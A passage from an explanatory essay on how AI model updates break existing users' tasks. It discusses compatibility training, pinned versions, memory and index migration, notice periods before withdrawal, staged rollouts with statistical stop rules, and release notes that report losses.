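MUSCLE compares predictions token by token, so Echterhoff and colleagues did not apply it to updates that change how the model divides text into tokens, such as Llama 2 to 3. It could also work poorly on models that reason at length before answering, because two versions can reach the same answer by different steps and the loss would penalise these harmless differences. Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so their results don't show whether this happens.

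All the training methods also depend on which examples they use. Preserving a model's answers on public benchmarks may do little to preserve its answers on the bookkeeper's invoices unless the training data include similar invoices. No change to training would have prevented Anthropic's faults of 2026, which were in the harness.

### Fixed versions and notice

Many APIs let customers request a dated version of a model, so that an update doesn't reach them until they switch. This works only if the vendor keeps everything behind the name the same, including the system prompt, default settings and harness. In October 2026, Google redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to a different model, so the same name no longer gave customers the same model. Chatbot users have even less protection, because vendors generally don't disclose which dated version a chatbot is running.

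Customers also store data that depends on a model, such as saved memories and search indexes. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing the new model on the old model's saved memories, rebuilding search indexes completely and keeping the source history where policy allows. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) describes training methods that keep old and new search data comparable, which can make rebuilding unnecessary.

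*ReLoRA* (2026) aims to minimise the time it takes, after a model update, to rebuild a customer's adapter to a required quality. If the customer defines quality as an average score, the rebuilt adapter can meet the requirement and still get many questions wrong that the old one got right.

Keeping an old model version available costs money even when few people use it. Suppose running it takes at least 64 chips at $2 an hour each, or about $92,000 a month. That is 92 cents per user with 100,000 users, but $92 per user with 1,000. A vendor could charge more for the old version or limit access to it, as OpenAI does with some older models.

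Before withdrawing a version that isn't dangerous, the vendor should give people time to run their own tasks on both the old version and its replacement. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice for GPT-4o. A task that someone does once a month has only about an even chance of coming up in that time, and a quarterly task has about one chance in six. The bookkeeper could miss a problem with quarterly tax returns unless she deliberately tested the new version on old ones.

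### Staged releases with stop rules

A gradual release, like those Anthropic promised after its 2026 faults, limits harm only if the vendor notices a problem and stops the release. The vendor should therefore decide beforehand which results would make it stop.

Suppose a product handles a million requests a day, 2 per cent of them in resumed sessions, and the new version gets 1 per cent of all traffic. The new version then handles about 200 resumed-session requests a day. If their success rate dropped from 80 to 50 per cent, a sequential test with an alarm at a score of 20 would detect the drop after about 15 of these requests, or roughly two hours. Detecting the same drop in the overall average would take about 70,000 requests, or a week at the new version's share of traffic.

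Watching more slices requires a higher alarm threshold. With 40 slices, raising the threshold from 20 to 800 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at no more than 5 per cent, and detecting a regression then takes a little over 30 requests in the affected slice. The vendor still has to keep the old version ready to run and know whether each request succeeded, which is easy to tell for code with tests and hard for advice.

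### Settings and release notes

Settings such as OpenAI's warmth controls or Claude Code's effort selector can let users keep a behaviour without the developer keeping the whole old model. But many people never change a setting, as Anthropic found when it lowered Claude Code's default effort.

A vendor could instead apply a new default only to new users and let existing users decide when to switch. But each additional setting makes testing harder. Five settings with three values each give 243 combinations, and a regression can occur in any of them.

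Release notes help people decide whether to switch and what to check. But a description of what changed, such as OpenAI's January 2026 note about its system prompt, doesn't show users what got worse. The update in the earlier example fixed 500 of 10,000 tasks and broke 300. A useful note for that update would give both numbers and describe what the broken tasks had in common.

Vendors have a reason to leave losses out, since competitors and journalists would quote them. But if the note listed invoices with merged cells among the losses, the bookkeeper could test a few of hers before switching.
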